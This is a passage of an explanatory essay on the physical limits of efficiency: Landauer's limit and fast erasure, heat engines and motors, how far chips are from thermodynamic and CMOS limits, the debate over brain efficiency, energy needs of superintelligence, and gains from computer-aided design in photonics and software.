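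Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 applies to a bit that is erased infinitely slowly. Erasing a bit stored as the position of a particle in a fluid requires dragging the particle to the correct side. Friction grows with speed, so dragging it the same distance in half the time takes twice the work.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work for complete erasure in a time τ. It lies between

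kT(ln 2 + t_d/2τ) and kT(ln 2 + 2t_d/τ),

where t_d is roughly the time the particle would need to drift between the two sides by itself. For a bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide in water, with traps half that distance apart, t_d is about a second. Erasing this bit in ten seconds takes at most 0.9kT, but erasing it in a tenth of a second takes at least 5.7kT. The two formulas differ by a factor of four in the extra work because a fast erasure can stop as soon as the particle is barely across the border. It then moves half as far, and at half the speed.

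The best-known tests of Landauer's limit were far from this optimum. Proesmans and colleagues found that the extra work was 5.7 times the minimum in the Lyon experiment and 3.1 times the minimum in the feedback trap of Jun and colleagues. Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues have since reached the minimum for a chosen final state (*Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, 2025). Their laser could give the trap almost any shape, and they changed the shape so that each part of the bead's probability distribution moved in a straight line at constant speed. The mathematics goes back to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move a pile of sand with the least effort.

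Erasure takes more work with cruder controls. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, consider equipment that can only tilt the trap and change its curvature. Very fast and nearly certain erasure then takes about twice as much work as with unrestricted controls, because the restricted controls move the whole distribution when only the half on the wrong side needs to move.

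A computer search can find good procedures when nobody knows the best one. In *Work as a function of protocol duration*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) store a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating beam in air. They trained a neural network on a simulation of the beam by repeatedly altering the network and keeping the best versions, then tried its procedures on the real beam. This method had earlier produced a way to erase a bit in about a thousandth of a second with a quarter of the work a simple procedure needed. At speeds where the simple procedure had become useless, the new ones failed in at most about 1% of erasures. Barros and colleagues also derived the minimum work for fast erasure, which still grows in proportion to 1/τ, and none of their procedures beat it.

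Erasing a bit quickly can take very little extra energy if the memory itself is fast. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of one electron. The shortest timescale for erasing it appears to be ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At room temperature that is about 25 millionths of a billionth of a second. The correction given in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* implies that erasing this bit in a billionth of a second would take less than a ten-thousandth of kT in extra energy. This assumes ideal control of the electron, which no present circuit has.

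### Size, materials and money

A power station has no cycle time to lengthen, because heat flows through it continuously. As *Optimal Heat Exchanger Area Distribution and Low-Temperature Heat Sink Temperature* explains, the surface area of its heat exchangers plays the role that time plays in a piston engine. The engine in Yvon's example could produce its peak power of 51.5 kilowatts at a higher efficiency if the wall were larger:

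| Efficiency | Wall area for the same power | Heat needed per unit of work |
|---|---|---|
| 29.3% | 1 | 3.41 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 2.50 |
| 45% | 2.1 | 2.22 |
| 49% | 8.9 | 2.04 |
| 49.9% | 86 | 2.004 |

The first 30% of extra area cuts fuel use by more than a quarter. Raising efficiency from 49% to 49.9% takes almost ten times the area but saves less than 2% of the fuel.

The other way to make an engine more efficient is to run it hotter, but its materials limit how hot it can run. The gas entering a modern turbine is at perhaps 1,900 K, while the nickel alloys in the blades melt at around 1,600 K. Ceramic coatings and cool air flowing through channels inside the blades keep them from melting, but the engine uses some of its work to compress that air. Many of the best alloys also contain rhenium, a metal that is mined at a rate of only about 60 tonnes a year worldwide. Hotter flames also produce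 more nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air.

Efficiency gains also shrink as the top temperature rises. The maximum efficiency calculated earlier for a gas turbine whose fuel heats the air from 750 K to 1,900 K was about 76%. Raising the top temperature to 2,100 K would be a great achievement in metallurgy or ceramics, but it would increase that maximum only to about 77%.

Electric motors follow the same pattern as they approach their limit of 100% efficiency. To deliver 1,000 watts of motion, a 95% efficient motor draws 1,053 watts and a 97.5% efficient one draws 1,026. The better motor gives off about half as much waste heat, 26 watts instead of 53, but uses only 2.6% less electricity. Halving the waste again would save another 1.3%. Much of the loss comes from the resistance of the copper windings, and halving that resistance with thicker wire takes twice the copper, so each step costs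 more than the one before and saves half as much electricity.

Whether the first step pays for itself depends on how many hours the motor runs. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the step would save about $160 a year on a 10-kilowatt motor that runs 6,000 hours a year, and about $5 on one that runs 200 hours. Halving the waste heat can still be worth a lot where heat is hard to remove, such as in a spacecraft.

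### What skill can change

The inequalities contain quantities that depend on the design, such as the conductance of a wall, the friction on a particle, and Θ. A better designer can improve these and find the best way to run a given machine. Many machines are far from the best available combination of speed and efficiency. The single-particle Stirling engine, for example, could in theory deliver about 100 times as much power as an earlier experimental version, in comparable units.

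The best efficiency also depends on cost. *Comparative Performance Analysis of a Simplified Curzon-Ahlborn Engine* notes that the early work on maximum power ignored the investment that a larger engine requires. Suppose the smallest wall in Yvon's example costs $1 million, and the fuel over the plant's life costs $10 million at 29.3% efficiency. The wall's cost rises in proportion to its area, while a more efficient plant uses less fuel. The total cost is then lowest at about 43% efficiency, where the wall costs $1.6 million and the fuel $6.8 million.

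If a new material made the wall ten times cheaper for the same conductance, the best efficiency would rise to about 47.5%, and the total cost would fall from $8.4 million to $6.5 million. Even better materials and cheaper factories would bring the best efficiency closer to 50%, but reaching exactly 50% would still require an infinitely large wall.

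## How far computing is from its physical limits

Computers have far more room for improvement than motors, power stations or solar cells, and a superintelligence would presumably run on them.

A computer's useful output is calculation, and all the electricity it uses ends up as heat. Engineers therefore measure its efficiency in operations per joule, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Operations on numbers with fewer bits take less energy.

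### From Landauer's limit to a limit on calculation

By Landauer's limit, one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits at room temperature. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that calls itself rough, converts this into a limit on calculation. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits, and the note allows about two more for intermediate steps. The limit is then

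3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

By the same note's figures, chips at the time performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for about a 3-million-fold improvement.

The limit on erasures per joule is well established, and refrigeration doesn't change it. At 30 K each erasure could release a tenth as much heat as at 300 K, but even an ideal refrigerator needs 9 joules of work to move each joule of that heat to surroundings at 300 K, which exactly cancels the gain.

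Ten erasures per operation is harder to defend. A simple circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates and 56 small adders, which together output 176 bits. Only 16 of these are the answer, but an ordinary chip overwrites all 176 when the next pair of numbers arrives. Counting all 176 erasures lowers the limit to about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, and the room for improvement to a little over 5 orders of magnitude. A multiplier that erased only 10 bits would have to undo its intermediate steps instead of overwriting them, which is a form of reversible computing.

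The figure of 10¹³ operations per joule was slightly too high for 8-bit numbers. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre using its newest chips, called Rubin and now in full production, can perform 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. Assuming Forethought's ten erasures per operation, that is about 6.6 orders of magnitude below the limit. These are peak rates, and real programs achieve less because the chips often have to wait for data.

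### What holds back ordinary chips

Nearly all chips use CMOS technology, in which transistors represent 0 and 1 by low and high voltages. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient such chips could become, and finds that nearly all the energy would go into switching transistors and charging the wires between them.

A transistor needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules to switch reliably, much more than Landauer's limit. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in each operation. Control circuits add many more, so Ho and colleagues allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. At the logarithmic midpoint of both ranges, an operation takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 18,000 times Landauer's limit for one bit.

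The wires use about as much energy again. A modern chip contains kilometres of them, and the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Capacitance has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, because thinner wires slow the signal down and better insulating materials tend to be too brittle to manufacture with. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would help more, cutting the energy by a factor of 49, but transistors barely switch off at such low voltages, so current leaks through them all the time.

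Ho and colleagues drew random values from all these ranges and arrived at a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of 5 in either direction. They assume that an operation on numbers with twice as many bits takes four times the energy, which makes the limit 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule for 16-bit numbers. That is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote.

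Newer chips have used up little of this room for improvement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives the power of a Rubin chip as 2.3 kilowatts. At that power, the chip is only about a quarter more efficient than the H100 in 16-bit calculations, and a 170-fold improvement remains before the CMOS limit. Much of the recent progress has come from using numbers with fewer bits, which can't continue for long because a number needs at least one bit. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year. At that rate, chips would reach the CMOS limit in about 15 years, whereas an improvement of 6.6 orders of magnitude would take 45 years.

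| Level | 8-bit operations per joule | Improvement over Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin chips in a data centre | 7 × 10¹² | – |
| CMOS limit | about 10¹⁵ | about 170 times |
| Landauer's limit, 176 erasures per operation | 2 × 10¹⁸ | about 300,000 times |
| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 4 million times |

The CMOS limit applies only to one class of chip designs. It does not cover chips that send signals as light, calculate inside their memory, use carbon nanotubes as wires, or recover the energy of each switching operation.

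### Whether the brain is already near the limit

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. He attributed this to the thousands of ions that a nerve cell has to pump in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and machine learning, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he used this estimate to argue against the prediction that an AI could quickly make itself vastly more efficient than people.

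The main reply came in April 2023 from a writer who goes by DaemonicSigil, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Cannell and DaemonicSigil gave very different minimums for the same tasks, here in electronvolts (eV):

| Task | Cannell | DaemonicSigil |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a reliable bit | about 1 eV | about 0.02 eV |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers | about 6,000 eV | less than 0.32 eV |
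| Moving a bit one millimetre | about 1 million eV | none |

Cannell's figure for a bit comes from the need for reliability. An energy barrier holds a bit in place, and random thermal motion carries the bit over a barrier of height E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) per attempt. A barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time, while one of 1 eV, about 56 times as high, would fail about once in 60 million billion attempts.

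DaemonicSigil replied that a computer doesn't have to waste the barrier's energy. It can lower the barrier gradually before erasing the bit and recover the energy, so only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit was. The physics is right, and the slow erasures in the Lyon experiment approached Landauer's limit by lowering and raising a barrier. But Cannell correctly answered that conventional chips turn the whole energy of a bit into heat at every switch.

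Cannell and DaemonicSigil disagreed about multiplication because Cannell was thinking of analogue signals. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, seems to do something like multiplying the incoming signal by a stored strength, and the size of its output depends on how many ions cross. If N ions cross at random, the number varies by about √N. Distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, ions, each with a small energy. DaemonicSigil objected that physics doesn't require a computer to multiply this way, and that a digital multiplier could need as little as 0.32 eV.

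However, no conventional digital chip could get anywhere near that. The CMOS limit of Ho and colleagues comes to about 5,300 eV for an 8-bit operation, close to Cannell's figure for an analogue one, though they used a different method. The brain may not need 8 bits. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for an average synapse, which by the same reasoning would take only about 1,000 ions, but he argues that the more precise synapses still account for most of the total.

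Cannell divides a wire into segments about a nanometre long and assumes that each must dissipate the energy of one bit. At 1 volt, his model gives roughly 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre, which is also what it takes to charge a real wire. The agreement seems to be partly a coincidence, because his model's energy is proportional to the voltage, whereas the real charging energy is proportional to the voltage squared. At 0.1 volts, a standard wire would need only about a tenth of his supposed minimum.

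DaemonicSigil pointed out that moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell considers both impractical inside a chip, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times too large and superconductors need cooling. DaemonicSigil replied that superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that Cannell's objections concern practicality rather than thermodynamics.

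Cannell and DaemonicSigil were largely discussing different kinds of limit. Cannell's figures are design-class and practical limits for computers that discard the energy of every bit, while DaemonicSigil's are universal. In the comments, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". Readers disagreed about who had caused the confusion. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* describes his original essay as clear on this point and the reply as a retreat to exotic machines, but a later post about the same contest, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, summarises his claim as being about a "fundamental physical frontier".

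Even if Cannell is right about conventional computers, it's not clear how much this would restrict a superintelligence. One commenter objected that it could build a brain the size of a factory. At Cannell's figure of 10 watts per brain, a 1-gigawatt power station could run 100 million brains.

Running faster also takes more power. Cannell calculates that an artificial brain running a thousand times faster than ours would use about 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster about 10 megawatts. The faster one would be hotter than the surface of the sun if it were still the size of a human brain. By the same calculation, the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would need about 100 kilowatts, which is less than a rack of 72 Rubin chips draws. An artificial brain running at that speed would have to be larger than a human brain to stay cool, and its longer wires would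 use more energy.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer wondered whether a computer could avoid his limit by never erasing anything. Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts that he gave up on the idea because the machine would have to keep a record of every step, and its memory would soon fill up. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way round this, now called uncomputation. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the result into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the intermediate results instead of erasing them.

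Ordinary logic can't run backwards. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate called the Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping both inputs and flipping a third bit only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND result, and applying the gate again returns it to 0.

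Suppose a computer has to find out whether three bits a, b and c are all 1:

1. It applies the gate to a and b, which puts "a and b" into a spare bit.
2. It applies the gate to the spare bit and c, which puts the answer into a result bit.
3. It applies the gate to a and b again, which returns the spare bit to 0.

The spare bit is ready for the next calculation, and the computer has erased nothing. This took three steps instead of two, and long calculations need roughly twice as many steps or more, depending on how much spare memory the computer has. The computer still has to erase the records it uses to correct errors, and old answers when it runs out of room for them.

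Reversible logic saves energy only if the electronics recover the charge in the wires. When a chip connects a wire suddenly to a fixed voltage, half of the energy supplied turns into heat in the wire's resistance. If the voltage rises gradually, over a time t much longer than the wire's natural charging time, the heat falls in proportion to 1/t. A rise lasting 100 times the charging time wastes about 2% as much energy as a sudden one. A resonator, the electrical equivalent of a pendulum, can then recover the charge and reuse it in the next cycle.

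Vaire, a company founded in London in 2021, has built a test chip called Ice River that works this way. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a set of capacitors, at 500 million cycles per second. A chip can't give out more energy than it takes in, so the 1.41 probably means that a regular circuit would use 1.41 times as much energy, which matches the 30%.

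A saving of 30% is about what ordinary chips gain in a year. Hannah Earley of Vaire told eeNews Europe that the company focused on the resonator in its first chip and deliberately kept the logic simple, and that a second chip is meant to be competitive in speed and size. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the early chips as proof of concept, not commercial products. Still, in 2023 Cannell described reversible computing as nearly a one-man field, naming Mike Frank, who has since helped develop Ice River.

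The greatest obstacle to reversible computing is speed. Earley told FirstPrinciples that a reversible chip running at half the speed draws a quarter of the power, so two such chips do the same work as one fast chip for half the power. But Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the cost of its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If a reversible chip cost the same, its owner would spend an extra $30,000 on the second chip to save $1,500 on electricity. This would be worthwhile only if chips became much cheaper relative to electricity, which a superintelligence that ran its own factories might achieve. Running slowly also gives transistors more time to leak, so beyond some point slower chips use more energy per operation.

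### The outermost bounds

Quantum mechanics limits how fast any computer can run, reversible or not. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. If all of its mass counts as energy, E is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the maximum is

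4 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Hans Bremermann had used a looser argument in 1962 to reach a similar figure, about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Memory has a limit too. Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that the information in a region can't exceed an amount proportional to its radius times the energy inside it. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

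These bounds don't guide engineering because nobody could build anything close to them. Lloyd's kilogram could use all its mass as energy for computing only if it turned into radiation and particles at hundreds of millions of degrees and something held them in a litre of space. It would also have to compute almost entirely reversibly. If each of its operations erased one bit at room temperature, it would give off about 4,000 times as much heat as the sun.

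The Margolus–Levitin bound doesn't limit operations per joule in the usual sense either, because E is the energy the computer contains, not the energy it uses. The bound is more informative about a single switch, which could change state at most about 10¹⁵ times a second with 1 eV available, roughly 500,000 times the clock rate of an H100.

### More computing without better chips

Forethought also estimates how much AI could gain from a larger energy supply and better software. It thinks better software could reduce the computing a program needs to learn the same things by about 12 orders of magnitude. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, the software would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain.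 Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is a blind search.

This estimate is not based on any law of physics. The comparison also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth, and the range of 4 to 10 is largely a matter of judgement. The true figure could be several orders of magnitude lower or higher.

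Forethought estimates that AI chips now use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply by a factor of 3,000. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI chips by a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing the sun's entire output from space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

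Even the estimate for Earth is extreme, because 3,000 times the world's average electricity generation of about 3.5 trillion watts would be about a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the surface. Even if the solar cells matched the record tandem cell's efficiency of 35.5%, the panels would cover slightly more area than all the land on Earth. The laws of physics allow this, but the estimate doesn't account for whether anyone would want it.

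### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach the opposite conclusion, that a superintelligence built from present kinds of chip would need far more power than civilisation has. They multiply four numbers:

- the power of a human brain, 12 watts;
- the energy a computer needs to do the same work as a brain, 2.7 × 10¹³ times as much;
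- the number of people it has to match, 8 billion;
- the margin by which it has to surpass them, a factor of 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The product is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, more than a trillion times the generating capacity of the United States. A machine that only had to surpass one person would still need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times that capacity.

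Stiefel and Coggan's argument depends almost entirely on the factor of 2.7 × 10¹³, which they took from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million nerve cells took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Scaled up to the 100 billion cells of a human brain, that is 7.7 × 10¹³ joules per simulated second. The brain itself uses 12 joules per second, so the ratio is 6.4 × 10¹², and their factor seems to be about four times too high even on their own data.

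The larger problem is the assumption that a computer has to imitate the biology of a brain to match its intelligence. A pocket calculator adds numbers with a tiny fraction of the energy it would take to simulate the nerve cells of a person doing the same sum. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must do the same amount of computation and reject the idea that clever programs could reduce it. They allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but give no reason why it couldn't save a factor of a billion.

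Their equation gives very different results with other estimates of what a brain does. Cannell puts the brain at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations over 30 years, a range centred on Forethought's figure. That is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which Rubin chips could perform at peak efficiency with about 15 to 1,500 watts. Taking 150 watts as a middle value:

| What the machine has to match | Power needed |
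|---|---|
| One person | 150 watts |
| 30,000 experts, at ten times their speed | 45 megawatts |
| 8 billion people, with a margin of 3 | 3.6 trillion watts |

The 30,000 experts roughly correspond to Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, and 45 megawatts is less than half the power of the data centre that NVIDIA describes. Matching all of humanity three times over would take about as much electricity as the world now generates. Nobody knows whether a program could do everything a brain does with the same number of operations, and moving data between chips would take additional power. But energy would rule out superintelligence only if the estimates of the brain's computation were too low by many orders of magnitude.

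Stiefel and Coggan conclude in their published paper that superintelligence is not impossible in principle, and that machines modelled more closely on biology might achieve it. This is a more modest claim than the title of their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*.

### Attempts to define intelligence per joule

Operations per joule measure calculation, not intelligence. Two recent papers propose measures that might show whether physics limits how much intelligence a given amount of energy can support.

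Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides a system's power by its score on a set of tasks. He then assumes that the score can be at most α times the number of irreversible operations the system performs, where α measures how well its program uses them. Since each such operation releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, the energy needed for a score of I is at least

kT ln 2 × I/α.

The bound follows directly from the assumption, which Perrier justifies by arguing that planning involves merging imagined futures and overwriting memories. But a reversible computer could, in principle, uncompute its discarded plans instead of erasing them. Perrier also does not derive a maximum for α, so a better program could always lower the bound. He says it is unclear how far the approach generalises.

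In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose two measures of efficiency, both in bits per joule. One is for learning, and counts the information a system acquires about the structure of its environment. The other is for control, and counts how much the system's actions influence what it later senses. For a system that reuses its memory, learning can't exceed Landauer's limit of 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. A system supplied with blank memory from outside can, like Maxwell's demon, give off almost no heat for a while, so they include the energy used to prepare that memory.

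These numbers depend on the chosen benchmark and don't provide a universal scale of intelligence. The known lower limit on the energy needed for learning is also far below what training uses. An AI model with a trillion 8-bit parameters stores at most 8 × 10¹² bits, which a perfectly efficient learner could acquire using about 23 billionths of a joule. Training a large model takes many megawatt-hours, and a single megawatt-hour is more than 10¹⁷ times that energy. Almost all of the energy used in training goes into the calculations that find the right parameters, and nobody has proved a minimum for the number a learner needs.

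## What better design methods have gained so far

Better design methods have produced gains on many problems, ranging from less than 1% to more than 50-fold. Much of that difference comes from how much room the earlier design left for improvement. Some of the clearest evidence comes from optics, where researchers can often calculate the best performance possible for any structure of a given size and material, then compare a computer's best design with that limit.

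### Bounds for structures nobody has thought of

Photonic devices control light with patterns of material that can be finer than the light's wavelength. To design one, an engineer can divide a small area into a grid and choose silicon or air for each square. A grid of 251 by 251 squares allows about 10¹⁸⁹⁶⁵ patterns, so no computer can try them all. In a method called inverse design, a program instead starts from one pattern, works out how a slight change to each square would affect the device's performance, adjusts all the squares and repeats. This method often produces better designs than engineers draw by hand, but the program stops when no small change helps. The engineer then can't tell whether a much better pattern is physically possible.

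A bound can settle this without examining any patterns. Light makes the charges in a material oscillate, and every structure must balance its power: whatever it draws from the light, it either absorbs or sends out again. Suppose that light arrives in one fixed form and makes the charges oscillate with strength c. In suitable units, the structure draws power c and sends out c², so it absorbs

c − c².

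At c = 0.8 the structure draws 0.8, sends out 0.64 and absorbs 0.16. At c = 0.5 it draws 0.5 and absorbs 0.25, the maximum. A structure of any shape therefore absorbs the most when it sends out half of the power it draws. Chao, Strekha and colleagues (2021), in *Physical limits on electromagnetic response*, add up these maxima over all the forms in which light can arrive. Their total agrees with older results for very small and very large objects, and some computer-designed structures come close to it.

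Harder problems need more than one overall balance, because power must also balance in every small part of the structure. Let P describe the oscillation of the charges everywhere, f(P) the performance, and C₁, C₂ and so on the imbalance in each part, which is zero for any real structure. The computer attaches a number φ to each imbalance and calculates

D = the maximum over all P of f(P) + φ₁C₁(P) + φ₂C₂(P) + …

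P may violate the balance here. But real structures are among the candidates, and the extra terms vanish for them, so D is at least as high as the best real performance for any choice of the numbers φ. The computer then looks for the φ that make D as low as possible. Unlike the search for a pattern, this search can't get stuck at an inferior solution, because any point that no small change improves is the best one. This method is called Lagrange duality.

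*Computational Bounds For Photonic Design* (Angeris, Vučković and Boyd, 2018) applied Lagrange duality to a simulated two-dimensional resonator, a device that traps waves. The resonator had to hold waves of three frequencies in three separate regions. The score measured how far the waves were from the target, so lower was better. Inverse design produced a design that scored 5,145, and the bound showed that no design could score below 4,733. The design's score was therefore at most 8.7% above the lowest that any designer, even a superintelligence, could achieve. The design and the bound each took less than ten minutes to compute on an ordinary computer.

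### Loose bounds and poor designs

In almost all the examples in Chao and Strekha's review, inverse design came within a factor of ten of the bound. A gap of that size can mean the bound is too loose. *Global T operator bounds on electromagnetic scattering* (2020) notes that some earlier bounds were many orders of magnitude above what the best structures achieved.

For example, researchers calculated the minimum size of a device that splits a beam of light equally among several outputs. When they required only the overall power to balance, the calculation suggested that a device about a third of a wavelength wide could serve any number of outputs. When they also required power to balance within each part of the device, the minimum size grew steadily with the number of outputs. Adding local balances also lowered the bound on how strongly a small structure can boost the light from a tiny source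 beside it, by several orders of magnitude.

In other cases the design was at fault. In *Bounds as blueprints*, Chao, Amaolo and colleagues (2025) worked on a two-dimensional version of the same problem, with a source next to a patterned square up to six wavelengths wide. The best patterns trap light for a long time, and tiny changes ruin them, so ordinary inverse design easily gets stuck. The team first started it from many patterns, including ten random ones, and kept the best result. Calculating the bound also gives an ideal oscillation of the charges. Usually no real structure can produce that oscillation, so the team next started from the pattern that came closest to producing it.

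For the largest squares, the new designs boosted the light more than a thousandfold. This was about five to nearly ten times the boost from ordinary inverse design, and within a factor of two of the bound. Most of the earlier gap was therefore due to poor design, and an even better designer could at most double the new result. These were simulations, though, and the program could fill a square with something between solid material and air. Chao and Amaolo's team expect a version that a factory could make to perform somewhat worse.

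Bounds have also become tighter. *Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics* (Miller and Monticone, 2026) describes a three-dimensional example in which local balances lowered the bound by more than a factor of ten. The new bound was close to the performance of the computer's designs and in places matched it.

These are mostly design-class limits. They apply to a given size and material, and usually only to structures that don't amplify light or change over time. Miller and Monticone list the assumptions behind each kind of bound and the known ways around the bounds. For example, a structure that amplifies light can exceed many of them, but it needs its own supply of energy. Other limits are harder to get around. The total amount of light that a non-magnetic object can absorb or scatter, added up over all frequencies, depends only on how many electrons it contains. A better shape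 can shift the absorption or scattering from one colour to another but can't increase the total.

*Heuristic Methods and Performance Bounds for Photonic Design* (2020) says that bounds of this kind either don't apply to many devices in practical use or are very difficult to compute for them. With standard software for one common method, doubling the number of unknowns makes the calculation take 11 to 16 times as long, although specialised programs now do better.

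### Detectors, coatings and code

In 2025 the physicist Mario Krenn and two colleagues published dozens of designs for gravitational-wave detectors that a computer program had found. Such detectors use laser beams to measure tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. In simulations with realistic constraints, the designs outperformed the best human proposals and could survey up to 50 times the volume of space. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, they could see up to about 3.7 times as far. One design sends the light round an extra ring several kilometres long, apparently using an idea that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Nobody has built any of these detectors yet.

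Another team used machine learning in 2025 to design roof coatings that reflect sunlight and radiate heat to the sky, and tested one outdoors on a model house. After four hours of midday sun, the roof with the new coating was about 20 °C cooler than a grey-painted roof, but only about 5 °C cooler than a white-painted one. White paint already reflects most sunlight, so there was less room for improvement.

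Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves computer programs. A language model proposes changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also made a routine for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could never have saved more than that.

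Code that nobody has tuned can be improved far more. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude, in a test, rewrote the code that trains a small language model and made it about 52 times faster. If the computer draws the same power throughout, the energy needed for training falls by about the same factor. But the figure depends heavily on how slow the original code was, and nobody has calculated how fast the code could be. Google's routine could not have become 52 times faster in the same way, because engineers had already worked on it.

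AI software has improved faster than the chips it runs on. According to estimates collected by Genewein and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 3 to 6 a year, while the computation that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Over ten years, a factor of 3 a year compounds to about 59,000, and a factor of 1.5 to about 58. Most of the improvement in software came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

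### Evolution's record

Evolution has had billions of years to improve its designs, with very uneven results. Some of its molecular motors are nearly perfect. One of them, F1-ATPase, is part of the machinery that makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells. Run in reverse, it breaks down ATP and turns a shaft by 120° for each molecule, with a torque of about 40 piconewton-nanometres (4 × 10⁻²⁰ newton-metres). A third of a turn is 2.09 radians, so the work is

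4 × 10⁻²⁰ × 2.09 = 8.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules,

or about 20kT. This is roughly all the free energy that one ATP molecule supplies in a typical cell. In 2011 Shoichi Toyabe, who had also led the experiment with the rotating bead, and his colleagues found that the most work the motor can do per step is nearly equal to this thermodynamic maximum. No designer could make it noticeably more efficient.

Some enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, have also reached a limit. Triosephosphate isomerase, which helps to break down sugar, works so fast that its speed depends mainly on how quickly molecules drift into it by diffusion. But in a 2011 survey of several thousand enzymes, the typical one was at least about a thousand times slower than diffusion allows. Making many of these enzymes faster may not help the cell, since speeding up one step in a chain of reactions does little if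 another step holds up the chain.

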